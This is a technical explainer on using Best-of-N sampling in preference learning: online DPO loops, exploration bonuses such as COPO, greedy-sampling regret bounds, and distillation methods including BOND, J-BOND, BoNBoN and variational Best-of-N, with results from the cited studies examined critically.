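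Connectivity also helps explain results on real datasets. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of several datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback comparisons. Anthropic's HH-RLHF data gave wider margins than SHP, but SHP had more than four times the connectivity and gave higher accuracy, 78.4% against 74.0%. In a synthetic experiment, they also varied the quality of the rejected responses. Connectivity was low when these responses were very bad or very good, and accuracy was consistently poor when connectivity was low. Xiao and colleagues' policies also did worse at both extremes. DPO also fits a Bradley-Terry loss, so the cause may be similar, but nobody in these studies measured the connectivity of Xiao and colleagues' pairs.

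### Scarce labels or scarce samples

*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* tests the trade-off in a synthetic task with 16 possible responses. Large N did best when there were few training pairs. From 8,192 pairs onwards, N = 2 matched or beat larger values, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

The real-data experiment used UltraFeedback prompts, responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and a strong existing reward model in place of human judges. Again, larger N helped most when pairs were few. A reward model trained on 2,048 pairs at N = 16 was as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs at N = 2, but it needed twice as many generated responses (32,768 versus 16,384).

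With plenty of real data, the different values of N performed about equally well, and N = 2 never overtook the others. The researchers suggest that connectivity matters less here because the test pairs weren't spread evenly over all possible responses. Best-against-worst pairing beat best-against-random pairing when pairs were few, but the two performed similarly when pairs were plentiful.

The resulting rule is to use a larger N when preference labels are scarce and a smaller N when generation is the bottleneck, using the saved compute to generate more pairs. These experiments support the rule more than the accuracy bound does, because the amount of data mainly scales the bound's error term as a whole and so does not change which N minimizes it.

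Labelling effort also depends on what counts as a label. The paper estimates that finding the best of N responses takes at most $\log_2 N$ pairwise comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, which takes N − 1 comparisons. If people can judge only two responses at a time, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 require 30,720 judgements, compared with 8,192 for the equally accurate N = 2 dataset. Large N saves human effort only when people can quickly pick the best of a group, as may be the case with images. When an automatic judge scores each response separately, it makes one judgement per sample, and the N = 2 dataset needed half as many samples and judgements as the N = 16 dataset.

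Developers can also change which responses they sample. The margin between two responses grows faster with N when more of the model's output falls between them in quality. The important comparisons for safety are between harmful and acceptable answers, so sampling many mediocre answers, which fall between the two, should help. In a test with N = 4 and 512 pairs, sampling more low-scoring responses improved accuracy on a safety dataset, while sampling more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

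N can vary by prompt. *BEACON* starts with three samples, then checks after each new one whether to continue, up to a maximum of 16. The paper also uses this method to build best-against-worst pairs over several rounds of DPO, and the average number of samples needed tended to fall in later rounds.

The rule about labels and generation comes from work on reward models, which only have to rank existing responses. A policy has to generate them, and at large N the chosen responses it trains on increasingly reflect the reward model's mistakes. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* leaves the effect on the final policy as an open question. Xiao and colleagues' results are more direct evidence for DPO. They suggest that pairing the best response with the worst requires between 5 and 20 samples, at least for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

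## Best-of-N as a sampler inside the online loop

Offline pairs go stale during training, whereas an online loop applies selection to the current policy's responses in every round. One round of online DPO with Best-of-N has five steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts.
2. Sample one response to each prompt from the current policy.
3. Sample N more responses from the same policy and keep the one that the reward model scores highest.
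4. Have a judge (a person, a reward model or another language model) compare the two responses. The preferred one becomes the chosen response and the other becomes the rejected one.
5. Update the policy with DPO on these pairs, then return to step 1 with the new policy.

The Best-of-N response sometimes loses to the single response. Even if the judge ranks responses exactly as the reward model does, this happens in one comparison out of N + 1 on average. A human judge will prefer the single response more often, and those preferences contain information that the reward model lacks.

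### Best against ordinary, or best against worst

A simpler loop repeats the offline rule every round and produces quite different pairs. It draws one batch of N responses per prompt and pairs the best with the worst.

Suppose each design samples six responses per prompt and uses the same reward model to select responses and to label the preferred one in each pair. Both designs then choose the best of the six. Best-against-worst pairing always rejects the worst. Pairing a single response with the best of the other five rejects the second-best of the six in a third of the pairs, and each of the four lower-ranked responses in a sixth. The table gives the average quantile of each response among the current policy's own responses, assuming no ties.

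| How the two responses arise | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary samples | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One ordinary sample and the best of five others | 0.86 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Best and worst of six | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.71 |

Before judging, two ordinary samples have the same average quality, whereas the best of five averages quantile 0.83 and its opponent averages 0.50. After judging, the gap between the chosen and rejected responses is only slightly wider than with two ordinary samples. The larger effect is that both responses improve, so more of the judge's comparisons are between good answers.

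It isn't obvious which design is better. Chen and colleagues' theory favours comparing good responses with each other, because this separates them more sharply. Xiao and colleagues' offline results favour a rejected response that is clearly worse than the chosen one. In their runs, using a response one standard deviation above the mean as the rejected one lowered scores by several points. If rewards are normally distributed, the second-best of six responses is on average about 0.6 standard deviations above the mean.

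### Why the loop needs variety

Most online loops rely on the policy's own randomness to produce new kinds of responses. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, call this passive exploration. It works badly when the policy rarely generates the best responses.

Bai and colleagues illustrate the problem with the extreme case of a policy that always gives the same answer to a prompt. New rounds then add nothing to the data's coverage, which is the range of responses in the comparisons. Best-of-N can't help, because all N responses are identical. DPO can't learn from the resulting pair either, because the terms for the chosen and rejected responses cancel.

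Best-of-N does help when the policy's answers still vary a little. If the policy answers the bread question with B 99% of the time and with the better answer D 1% of the time, two ordinary samples include D in about 2% of rounds. Pairing one ordinary sample with the best of five others raises this to almost 6%, because D reaches the judge whenever it appears among the six samples.

Very rare answers remain unlikely, however, because selection can make a response at most N times as likely. Suppose a round has 20,000 prompts with six samples each, and every prompt has an excellent answer that the policy writes once in a million attempts. The chance of sampling even one of those answers is only about 11%. Selection can compound over rounds, as the rule for repeated selection shows, but a policy trained on samples can't learn directly from a response that never appears. Training on other responses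 would first have to make that response more likely.

### Main agents and enhancers

The two-sampler loop comes from *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which divides the sampling between a "main agent" and an "enhancer". The main agent is the best policy according to the data collected so far, and the one developers will eventually use. The enhancer only supplies informative answers to compare with the main agent's. Its answers don't need to be good, which leaves a lot of freedom in designing it.

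In their theory, the enhancer looks for comparisons whose outcome the data do not yet predict well. Suppose that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features $\phi(x,y)$, with unknown weights. The uncertainty about a comparison between $y$ and $y'$ is then proportional to

$$\Gamma = \sqrt{v^\top \Sigma^{-1} v}, \qquad v = \phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ summarises the feature differences in all earlier comparisons. The uncertainty $\Gamma$ is small if earlier pairs differed in the same way as the new one, and large if the new pair differs in a direction that the data barely cover. The enhancer maximises this uncertainty relative to the main agent, under the constraint that $\beta$ times its KL divergence from the main agent must not exceed the uncertainty it gains.

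With this enhancer, Xiong and colleagues prove that the loop finds a nearly optimal policy even without an offline dataset that covers the good responses. The number of comparisons it needs grows roughly as $d^2/\epsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features and $\epsilon$ is the error. If a diverse offline dataset is available, the loop doesn't need deliberate exploration, and the reference policy can serve as the second sampler.

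Neural networks have no such formula for uncertainty, so practitioners need a substitute that differs only slightly from the main agent. Xiong and colleagues list three options: comparing responses from checkpoints at different stages of training, as Anthropic did; varying the sampling temperature, as Meta did for Llama 2; and using the Best-of-N version of the main agent. For N = 8, the KL divergence of the Best-of-N version from the main agent is at most 1.2 nats.

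Best-of-N meets the requirement to stay close, but it doesn't measure uncertainty. It selects responses that the current reward model scores highly. If the reward model underrates an unusual but good kind of answer, such answers are less likely to reach the judge. With N = 5, a response with a median reward score is less than a third as likely to come from the Best-of-N sampler as from the ordinary policy, even though the theoretical enhancer might favor it.

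Xiong and colleagues' first experiment tested the loop without Best-of-N. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters for three rounds, with the reference policy as the second sampler and a larger reward model in place of human judges. The online method used 25,000 offline comparisons and 52,000 new ones, while offline DPO used the same total, all offline. The online method reached an average reward of 2.67, against 2.15 for offline DPO. When GPT-4 compared the two on 100 prompts, the online method won 42, lost 13 and tied the rest.

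New labels may account for only part of that gain. Xiong and colleagues also tried a method that fits a reward model to the offline labels, then samples in stages from policies that increasingly favour its scores. This reached 2.59 without any new labels. On 100 prompts from a different dataset, it won 35 comparisons against offline DPO and lost 14, while the online method won 25 and lost 21.

A larger experiment used Best-of-N with Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model. With N = 8, the length-controlled win rate reached 24.17% after three rounds. In the second round, the loop overtook both offline DPO and repeated fine-tuning on winners. The uncorrected win rate was 30.49%, so longer answers probably explain some of the model's apparent quality. The experiment had no matching run with an ordinary second sampler, so it doesn't show how much Best-of-N contributed.

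Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, turned this work into a public recipe and changed the sampling. Instead of comparing the ordinary policy with its best-of-8 version, they compared the best-of-8 version with a worst-of-8 version. Their reasoning was that the theory calls for two samplers that differ as much as possible, and moving both sides increases the difference more than moving one. In practice, this is best-against-worst pairing. They draw half the responses at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7, rank them with a reward model, and discard pairs of identical responses. (The paper describes the samplers as best-of-8 and worst-of-8 but also mentions generating 16 responses per prompt.)

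The recipe ran for three rounds with 20,000 prompts each. Every round trained on all the pairs collected so far and kept the original supervised model as the reference policy. The 8-billion-parameter model's LC win rate rose from 10.2% after supervised fine-tuning to 31.3%, compared with 22.5% for offline DPO. The loop differed from offline DPO in the source of the responses, how they were selected and how often they were refreshed, so the 8.8-point difference can't be credited to selection alone.

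### The online test by Bai and colleagues

Bai and colleagues ran a more direct test in an appendix, adding a best-of-5 opponent to online DPO. They compared it with their main proposal, a different exploration method called Count-based Online Preference Optimization (COPO). The online DPO and COPO figures match their three-round results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had an LC win rate of 22.92% before this training.

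| Method | LC win rate |
|---|---|
| Online DPO | 33.17% |
| Online DPO with a best-of-5 opponent | 34.12% |
| COPO | 35.54% |

Best-of-N added 0.95 points, much less than the 3.5 points it added in the same researchers' offline test. A smaller gain is plausible, since online DPO already trains on some of the policy's own responses. But the comparison has no error bars, and 0.95 points is within AlpacaEval 2's usual sampling error, so it may not be a real gain. Online DPO also peaked at 33.91% in its second round, only 0.21 points below the Best-of-N result.

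The comparison also doesn't control for computation, because Best-of-N generates several times as many responses per prompt. It doesn't clearly isolate the effect of selection either. In Bai and colleagues' standard procedure, the policy generates one response per prompt at temperature 0, so it always picks the most probable next token. PairRM then ranks this response with the two already in UltraFeedback, and the best and worst of the three form the pair. A best-of-5 opponent needs random sampling, because all five responses would be the same at temperature 0. Adding this opponent therefore probably changed the variety and source of the responses as well as their quality.

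Bai and colleagues trained COPO with LoRA, which updates a small set of added weights, but updated every parameter in their baselines. They present LoRA as a handicap that COPO overcame. That may be right, but the difference in training also makes it harder to attribute COPO's lead to how it explores.

### A bonus for unfamiliar responses

COPO adds a reward for novelty to the DPO objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; -\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{1}{\sqrt{n(x,y)+\lambda}}\right]$$

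Here $n(x,y)$ is the number of times that response $y$ to prompt $x$ has appeared in the data, $\alpha$ sets the strength of the bonus, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring $\lambda$, a response seen 100 times earns a tenth of the bonus of a response seen once. The form comes from a standard idea in reinforcement learning, optimism in the face of uncertainty. An optimistic learner scores each option at the top of its plausible range, so it tries little-known options until it has evidence that they are bad.

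Exact counts would be useless for language because a long response almost never appears twice. COPO instead estimates counts with a small "coin-flipping" network. Each time a response appears, the training procedure simulates a fresh set of coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1, and uses them as the network's target. The network can't predict these random flips, so for a response that has appeared $m$ times, its best prediction for each coin is the average of the $m$ flips.

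That average is exactly +1 or −1 after one appearance and tends towards zero with more appearances. Its square is $1/m$ on average, so squaring the network's outputs gives an estimate of $1/n$. Averaging over the network's 20 outputs reduces the noise. The network's input is the language model's internal representation of the prompt and response, not the text itself, which lets similar responses share a count. A new response that rewords a common one should therefore earn little.

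Best-of-N explores by selecting which of the policy's responses reach the judge, based on quality, while COPO explores by changing the policy itself so that it writes unfamiliar responses more often in the next round. In a parallel experiment with Zephyr, however, COPO's responses grew longer in the third round and the LC win rate fell from 27.21% to 26.91%. Bai and colleagues suspect that the novelty bonus encouraged longer sentences because they were new.

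The size of the bonus also matters. On Llama-3, the final LC win rate was 33.76% with $\alpha = 0.01$, 35.54% with 0.1 and 34.82% with 0.5. With $\alpha = 0.01$, COPO scored slightly below online DPO with a best-of-5 opponent, so its advantage in the main comparison depends on choosing $\alpha$ well.

Other parts of the loop mattered at least as much as exploration. Replacing PairRM with ArmoRM, a judge 20 times larger, raised COPO's LC win rate from 35.54% to 41.78%. Replacing DPO with KTO, a loss that needs only good-or-bad labels for individual responses, gave 35.90% without an exploration bonus and 37.10% with COPO's.

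### When prompts and preference data are scarce

Exploration should matter more when the initial dataset covers fewer responses. To test this, Bai and colleagues repeated their Llama-3 experiment with only 20% of UltraFeedback. They included SELM, an earlier method with a different exploration bonus, but left out Best-of-N.

| Method | Full data, round 3 | 20% of data, round 1 | 20%, round 2 | 20%, round 3 |
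|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 33.17% | 26.60% | 28.01% | 28.16% |
| SELM | 34.67% | 27.81% | 28.79% | 29.25% |
| COPO | 35.54% | 28.32% | 30.14% | 31.80% |

COPO's lead over online DPO grew from 2.4 points with the full dataset to 3.6 with the reduced one. COPO also kept improving in the third round, when online DPO had nearly stopped. This is the best evidence in these experiments that exploration helps. SELM's results support this less well, because its lead shrank from 1.5 points to 1.1. Fewer prompts also mean fewer training updates, so the experiment does not vary coverage alone.

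Li and colleagues give a reason to doubt bonuses like SELM's. As they describe it, the bonus trains the reward model both to fit the preference labels and to raise the highest value any policy could achieve on the KL-regularised objective. The aim is for the reward model to give high scores to responses it has no evidence about. For each prompt, this highest value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, the quantity from the exact solution.

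The flaw is that the reward's zero point is arbitrary. Adding 10 points to every response's score raises $\beta \log Z(x)$ by 10, but changes neither the fit to the labels nor the resulting policy. Training can therefore make the bonus arbitrarily large without favouring unfamiliar responses. Li and colleagues prove that training with this bonus leads to the same policies as training without it. They also show that, for several other divergence measures, the bonus is counterproductive because it favours responses that the reference policy already generates often.

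The proof depends on leaving the scores' zero point free. If the scores were required to average zero over the reference policy's responses, the same algebra would make the bonus equal to $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which does favour moving away from the reference policy. An implementation that fixes the zero point this way could still explore, so the proof doesn't settle whether SELM's small gains are real. Li and colleagues propose a corrected bonus that gives more weight to responses the reference policy rarely writes, and report that it generally outperforms passive exploration.

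### The proof that greedy sampling is enough

A theoretical result from 2025 challenges the need for any of these methods. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* analyses a loop without optimism, bonuses or Best-of-N. In each round, the current policy writes one response and the reference policy writes the other. A judge compares them, the learner refits its reward model to all the comparisons so far, and the next policy is the exact solution of the KL-regularised problem for that reward model. "Greedy" here means using the reward estimates without adjusting them for uncertainty, not sampling at temperature 0.

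The paper measures performance by regret, the total shortfall in the KL-regularised objective compared with the best policy over $T$ rounds. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it proves that with high probability

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T) = O\big(e^{1/\beta}\, d\, \log(|\mathcal{R}|\,T/\delta)\big)$$

Here $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions that the learner considers, $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $d$ measures how often new comparisons can still be surprising after earlier ones. If $d$ stays modest, the regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, so the average regret per round soon becomes small. Earlier optimistic algorithms achieve the same rate, but they need a lot of computation to estimate uncertainty. The paper proves a similar result for preferences that don't follow any reward function.

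The argument rests on the KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, every policy that could be optimal satisfies

$$e^{-1/\beta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \;\le\; e^{1/\beta}$$

The KL penalty ensures that no response that matters to the optimal policy is extremely rare under the reference policy, so sampling from the reference policy in every round provides some coverage of everything the learner needs. Without the penalty, the best policy might put all its probability on a response that the reference policy hardly ever produces, and the guarantee would fail. The penalty also explains why the second sampler can simply be the reference policy, a choice that Xiong and colleagues needed a diverse offline dataset to justify.

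The difficulty is the factor $e^{1/\beta}$, which is 2.7 for $\beta = 1$ but about 22,000 for $\beta = 0.1$, the value that both Xiong and colleagues and Dong and colleagues used. This factor applies when rewards span only one point. The scores of the five bread answers span 3.1 points, which would raise the factor at $\beta = 0.1$ to $e^{31}$, or about 29 trillion. Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that passive exploration can need a number of samples exponential in $1/\beta$. The two results are compatible, because greedy sampling can be efficient as the number of rounds grows and still be very inefficient when the KL penalty is weak.

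In practice, training can move a policy a long way. Dong and colleagues note that in Anthropic's early RLHF work, the average ratio between the trained and initial policies exceeded $e^{25}$. At that ratio, the trained policy would produce a response about 72 billion times as often as the initial policy. Comparisons with the reference policy can't cover such responses one by one. But the theorem gives only an upper bound on the penalty for not exploring. The actual penalty may be much smaller, because a reward model that generalises well can learn about rare responses from more common ones.

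The other assumptions fit language models only loosely:

- The set of candidate reward functions must contain the true one. The paper says that standard techniques can extend the result from finite to infinite sets, but no reward model is likely to represent people's preferences perfectly.
- The learner must find the exact optimal policy in every round. Real DPO runs stop well short of it.
- The labels must come from the true preferences. In the experiments above, a fixed reward model supplied them, so even perfect exploration could only find what that reward model scores highly.
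- The reference policy must stay the same. Bai and colleagues replace it with the latest policy after each round. If every round reached its exact solution for the same reward, three rounds would have the same effect as one round with a third of the original $\beta$, and the bound on the ratio would loosen accordingly.

The paper's simulations support the theorem in a setting that suits it, with six possible responses, a simple linear model of preferences and $\beta = 1$. In the simulation with general preferences, the second response came from the reference policy, from the current policy, or from the best of three samples from the current policy. All three versions learned at a similar rate, although regret was slightly higher with the reference policy. With only six responses and a strong KL penalty, good responses are easy to find, so Best-of-N has little opportunity to help. Comparing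 the same three samplers on a language model, with $\beta = 0.1$ and equal computation, would better test whether the extra samples are worthwhile.

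## Distilling the Best-of-N distribution into the policy

An online loop uses Best-of-N to find useful comparisons, so the trained policy is only indirectly linked to Best-of-N. BoN distillation trains the policy to match the Best-of-N distribution $\pi_N$ directly, so that a single response has the quality of the best of N.

Sessa and colleagues called this approach BOND, for Best-of-N Distillation. Besides fine-tuning the policy on winning responses, one can use the formula for $\pi_N$ to estimate how likely Best-of-N is to return any response the policy generates, and adjust the policy accordingly.

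### Forward KL, backward KL and their sum

The forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, penalises a policy for assigning low probability to responses that Best-of-N often selects. The backward (or reverse) KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_N)$, penalises it for generating responses that Best-of-N rarely selects.

With a perfectly flexible policy and unlimited training, minimising either one would give $\pi_N$. The choice matters because real policies are limited. Suppose an answer to the bread question has two sentences, each in a technical or a plain style. Answers that keep to one style are good, and answers that mix them are bad. Best-of-N returns an all-technical answer 49.95% of the time, an all-plain one 49.95% of the time, and a mixed one 0.1% of the time. The policy is too simple to remember its first sentence, so it makes each sentence technical with the same probability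 $p$, independently. The best $p$ depends on the objective:

| Objective | Best $p$ | All plain | Mixed | All technical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.5 | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Backward KL | 0.001 | 99.8% | 0.2% | almost never |
| Equal sum of both | 0.13 | 75% | 23% | 2% |

(The last two objectives have equally good mirror-image solutions that favour technical answers.)

The forward KL keeps both good styles, at the price of writing a bad answer half the time. The backward KL nearly eliminates bad answers but abandons one of the good styles. The weighted sum, called the Jeffreys divergence, lands in between:

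$$J_w = (1-w)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_\theta) + w\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_N)$$

Training on the forward part is ordinary fine-tuning on winners. For the backward part, substituting the Best-of-N formula gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_N) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log q(y)\big] - \log N$$

Minimising this objective is the same RLHF problem that Best-of-N solves, with the log quantile as the reward and a penalty weight of $1/(N-1)$. The policy can therefore be trained with REINFORCE or PPO.

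The quantile $q(y)$ is unknown, but it can be estimated simply by drawing some responses from the reference policy and computing the fraction that score no higher than $y$. Sessa and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the quantile, using only one reference response per prompt at each step, and got very similar results.

The comparison of divergences on XSum, a news summarisation dataset, used a fine-tuned T5 model as the policy and another T5 model to score whether the article supported the summary. Each quantile estimate used 16 reference samples. For N = 4, 8 and 16, weighting the forward and backward KL equally brought the policy close to the target by both measures. It also raised the log quantile about as much as the backward KL alone did, and more than the forward KL alone. This is a better compromise than in the toy example, probably because a language model can learn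 several kinds of good answer without also producing bad mixtures of them.

### Repeated best-of-2 in place of a large N

If a developer distils best-of-64 directly to get a strong policy, sampling the winners takes 64 responses per prompt, and small errors in a response's quantile become large errors in its target weight. Mistaking a quantile of 0.93 for 0.90 changes the weight by a factor of about 8 at N = 64, but by only 3% at N = 2. It is also hard to know in advance which N is strong enough without encouraging the policy to exploit the reward model.

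Sessa and colleagues therefore repeatedly distil best-of-N with a small N. They keep a copy of the policy, called the anchor, and train the policy to match best-of-2 of the anchor. Then they replace the anchor with the improved policy and repeat. By the composition rule, each round doubles the effective N if the policy matches its target exactly, so six such rounds would reach best-of-64.

On XSum, they updated the anchor every 1,000 steps and compared this iterative method with distilling a fixed N of 4, 8 or 16. The fixed-N runs stopped improving, starting with the smallest N. The iterative runs kept improving, and did so faster with best-of-4 than with best-of-2. Iteration let training go further with few samples per prompt, but both approaches reached about the same log quantile at the same KL divergence from the reference policy.

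### One step of J-BOND

J-BOND is the practical version of this algorithm, and its name refers to the Jeffreys divergence. For each prompt, one update works as follows:

1. Sample one response from the current policy and two from the anchor.
2. Fine-tune the policy on the better of the two anchor responses. This response is a sample from best-of-2, so this step reduces the forward KL.
3. Give the policy's response a reward of $-\log 16$, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchor responses, and 0 otherwise. Subtract the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the anchor's, and use the result in a REINFORCE update. This step approximately reduces the backward KL.
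4. Optionally, add a further penalty for moving away from the anchor, with weight $\gamma$.
5. Move the anchor's weights a small fraction $\eta$ of the way towards the policy's:

$$\theta_{\text{anchor}} \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta_{\text{anchor}} + \eta\,\theta$$

Suppose the anchor answers the bread question with A and D. J-BOND fine-tunes the policy on D. If the policy's own answer is C, it loses to both and receives −2.77. If the answer is B, it beats A and receives 0.

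The reward stands in for $\log q$, which two anchor samples are too few to estimate directly. A response at quantile $q$ loses to both with probability $(1-q)^2$, so if losing costs $\alpha$, the expected reward is $-\alpha(1-q)^2$. Sessa and colleagues chose $\alpha$ to make this correct for a median response:

$$-\alpha\left(1-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 = \log\tfrac{1}{2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \alpha = 4\log 2 = \log 16$$

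At other quantiles, the match is only approximate:

| Quantile among the anchor's responses | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, $\log q$ | −4.61 | −2.30 | −1.39 | −0.69 | −0.29 | −0.11 |
| Expected J-BOND reward | −2.72 | −2.25 | −1.56 | −0.69 | −0.17 | −0.03 |

J-BOND penalises the worst responses too little, because its penalty can't exceed 2.77 while the true penalty has no limit. Its overall strength is still close to that of exact best-of-2. A policy that fully optimised J-BOND's reward against a fixed anchor would beat the anchor 67.6% of the time and drift 0.21 nats from it, compared with 66.7% and 0.19 nats for exact best-of-2. Sessa and colleagues also tried a separate reward for responses that beat only one of the two anchor samples, but saw no benefit.

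The anchor moves continuously, so there are no separate rounds. With $\eta = 0.02$, it moves about as fast as an anchor replaced every 50 steps.

### J-BOND on the Gemma models

Sessa and colleagues tested J-BOND on Google's Gemma 2B and 7B models, using conversational prompts and a large reward model. On the 7B model, the continuously moving anchor gave the same reward as one replaced every 50 steps, but with much less drift from the reference policy. They varied the weight $w$ from 0 to 1, and equal weighting gave the best trade-off between reward and drift. On the 2B model, a faster anchor raised the reward sooner. A larger $\gamma$ slowed the drift and improved the trade-off.

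The main comparison, on the 7B model, was with REINFORCE, trained on the raw reward with two samples per prompt and a KL penalty weight of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 or 1. Its final reward and KL divergence from the reference depended heavily on this weight, and the largest weight gave the lowest reward. J-BOND's reward kept rising as its divergence grew steadily, and at a given divergence its reward was higher than that of any of the four REINFORCE runs. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that developers don't have to choose a penalty strength beforehand. Developers do have to decide when to stop training, because the moving anchor never keeps the policy near the original reference.

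The gains on other tests varied. The table gives the best checkpoint from each method. The last three rows show average scores from Google's Gemini model, which compared the answers with those of another model on a scale from −1.5 (much worse) to 1.5 (much better).

| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28.0 |
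| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.3 | 54.1 |
| Against Mistral 7B v1 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Against Mistral 7B v2 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Against Mixtral 8x7B | 0.04 | 0.07 |

The GSM8K gain is large, but the differences in judged answer quality are tiny, and the results have no error bars. The comparison also changes several things at once. J-BOND uses ranks instead of raw scores, adds fine-tuning on winners, and measures drift from a moving anchor rather than from REINFORCE's fixed reference. Running REINFORCE with the same moving anchor would help show how much the Best-of-N target itself contributes.

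Google has used the method to train released models. Sessa and colleagues report that Google fine-tuned Gemma 1.1, RecurrentGemma and CodeGemma 1.1 with J-BOND. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google based Gemma 3's reinforcement learning phase on "improved versions of BOND" and of two methods that average the weights of several reward models or policies. The rewards came from human feedback, code execution and mathematics problems with known answers. The report shows that Google still found BOND useful in 2025, but not how much it helped, because it neither describes the improvements nor includes a comparison without BOND.

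### BoNBoN: winners plus a calculated gap

BOND needs new samples throughout training. BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, aims for the same distribution with a fixed dataset. The reference policy writes N responses to each prompt, and training uses the best one, $y_w$, and the worst one, $y_l$. The loss combines fine-tuning on the best response with an IPO-style squared loss on the pair:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_w) - \Delta_{\pi_\theta}(x,y_l) - g_N\big)^2\Big]$$

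In ordinary IPO, the developer has to choose the target gap by trial and error. Here it follows from the Best-of-N formula. When responses rarely repeat, $\Delta_{\pi_N}(x,y) = \log N + (N-1)\log q(y)$. The $\log N$ terms cancel, so the average gap between the best and worst responses is

$$g_N = (N-1)\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\log q(y_w)] - \mathbb{E}[\log q(y_l)]\big)$$

The log quantile of the best response averages $-1/N$. The quantile of the worst has density $N(1-u)^{N-1}$, and its logarithm averages $-(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N)$. The difference removes the final term of the sum:

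$$g_N = (N-1)\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

For N = 8, the gap is $7 \times 2.593 = 18.15$ nats, so the ratio of the best response's probability to the worst's should be about 76 million times larger under the trained policy than under the reference policy. The gap is 1 nat for N = 2 and almost 50 nats for N = 16.

This value is an average, and the right gap differs between pairs. Under best-of-8, the gap should be 15.4 nats for responses at quantiles 0.9 and 0.1, and 27.3 nats for responses at 0.99 and 0.02. The loss pushes both gaps towards 18.15. The exact Best-of-N policy therefore doesn't quite minimise the squared loss, although Gui and colleagues designed the objective with that policy as its solution.

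Like DPO's loss, the squared loss controls only the gap between the two responses, so the loss can fall while both become less likely. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. Fine-tuning on the best response prevents this by keeping its probability high. Gui and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.005, which made the two terms contribute about equally to the loss.

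Gui and colleagues tested BoNBoN with N = 8 on Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, using Anthropic's dialogue data and Reddit summarisation. Fine-tuning on the winners alone barely improved on the reference policy. DPO and IPO could match BoNBoN's win rate, but only with more drift, and in some cases they almost doubled the average response length. In the dialogue examples they show, the BoNBoN model won about 85% of comparisons with the reference policy, close to the theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8. Other values of the target gap either lowered the win rate substantially or changed the response length more.

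The BoNBoN experiments used the same reward model to select the training responses and to score the results. They therefore measure how well BoNBoN copies that reward model's selections, but they don't test whether people would prefer its answers.

### Variational Best-of-N: the backward KL alone

Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, minimise only the backward KL. They use PPO, with a fixed reference policy and a fixed N. They derive a lower bound on their objective that shows the link to ordinary RLHF:

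$$(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log q_<(y)\big] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $q_<(y)$ is the share of reference responses that score strictly lower than $y$. N appears only as a multiplier, so distilling best-of-100 takes no more samples than distilling best-of-4. The added computation comes from estimating the quantiles, which Amini and colleagues do once, before training. They used 200 reference samples per prompt in their summarisation experiment. A smaller test with N = 10 used 32 samples per prompt, which took 10 minutes on one GPU and gave competitive results.

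They also tested statistically whether smaller sets of samples gave the same reward distribution as 600 samples. They detected no difference for any of 5,000 prompts with 250 samples, and a difference for only 6% of prompts with five, but a test on five samples would miss most errors. Best-of-N with a large N depends on accurate quantiles near the top of the reward range, where a small sample is least informative.

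In the first experiment, Amini and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. For each method, they varied N or the penalty weight and checked which of the resulting policies were on the Pareto front, meaning that no other trained policy did better on both performance and drift.

| Method | Share of the front, win rate against KL | Share of the front, average reward against KL |
|---|---|---|
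| Variational Best-of-N | 50% | 50% |
| DPO | 42% | 10% |
| PPO on the raw reward | 4% | 33% |
| BoNBoN | 4% | 7% |

These shares are a rough measure because they partly depend on how many settings of each method happen to fall near the front. BoNBoN's poor result is still useful to weigh against Gui and colleagues' own experiments. Fine-tuning on winners also did badly here.

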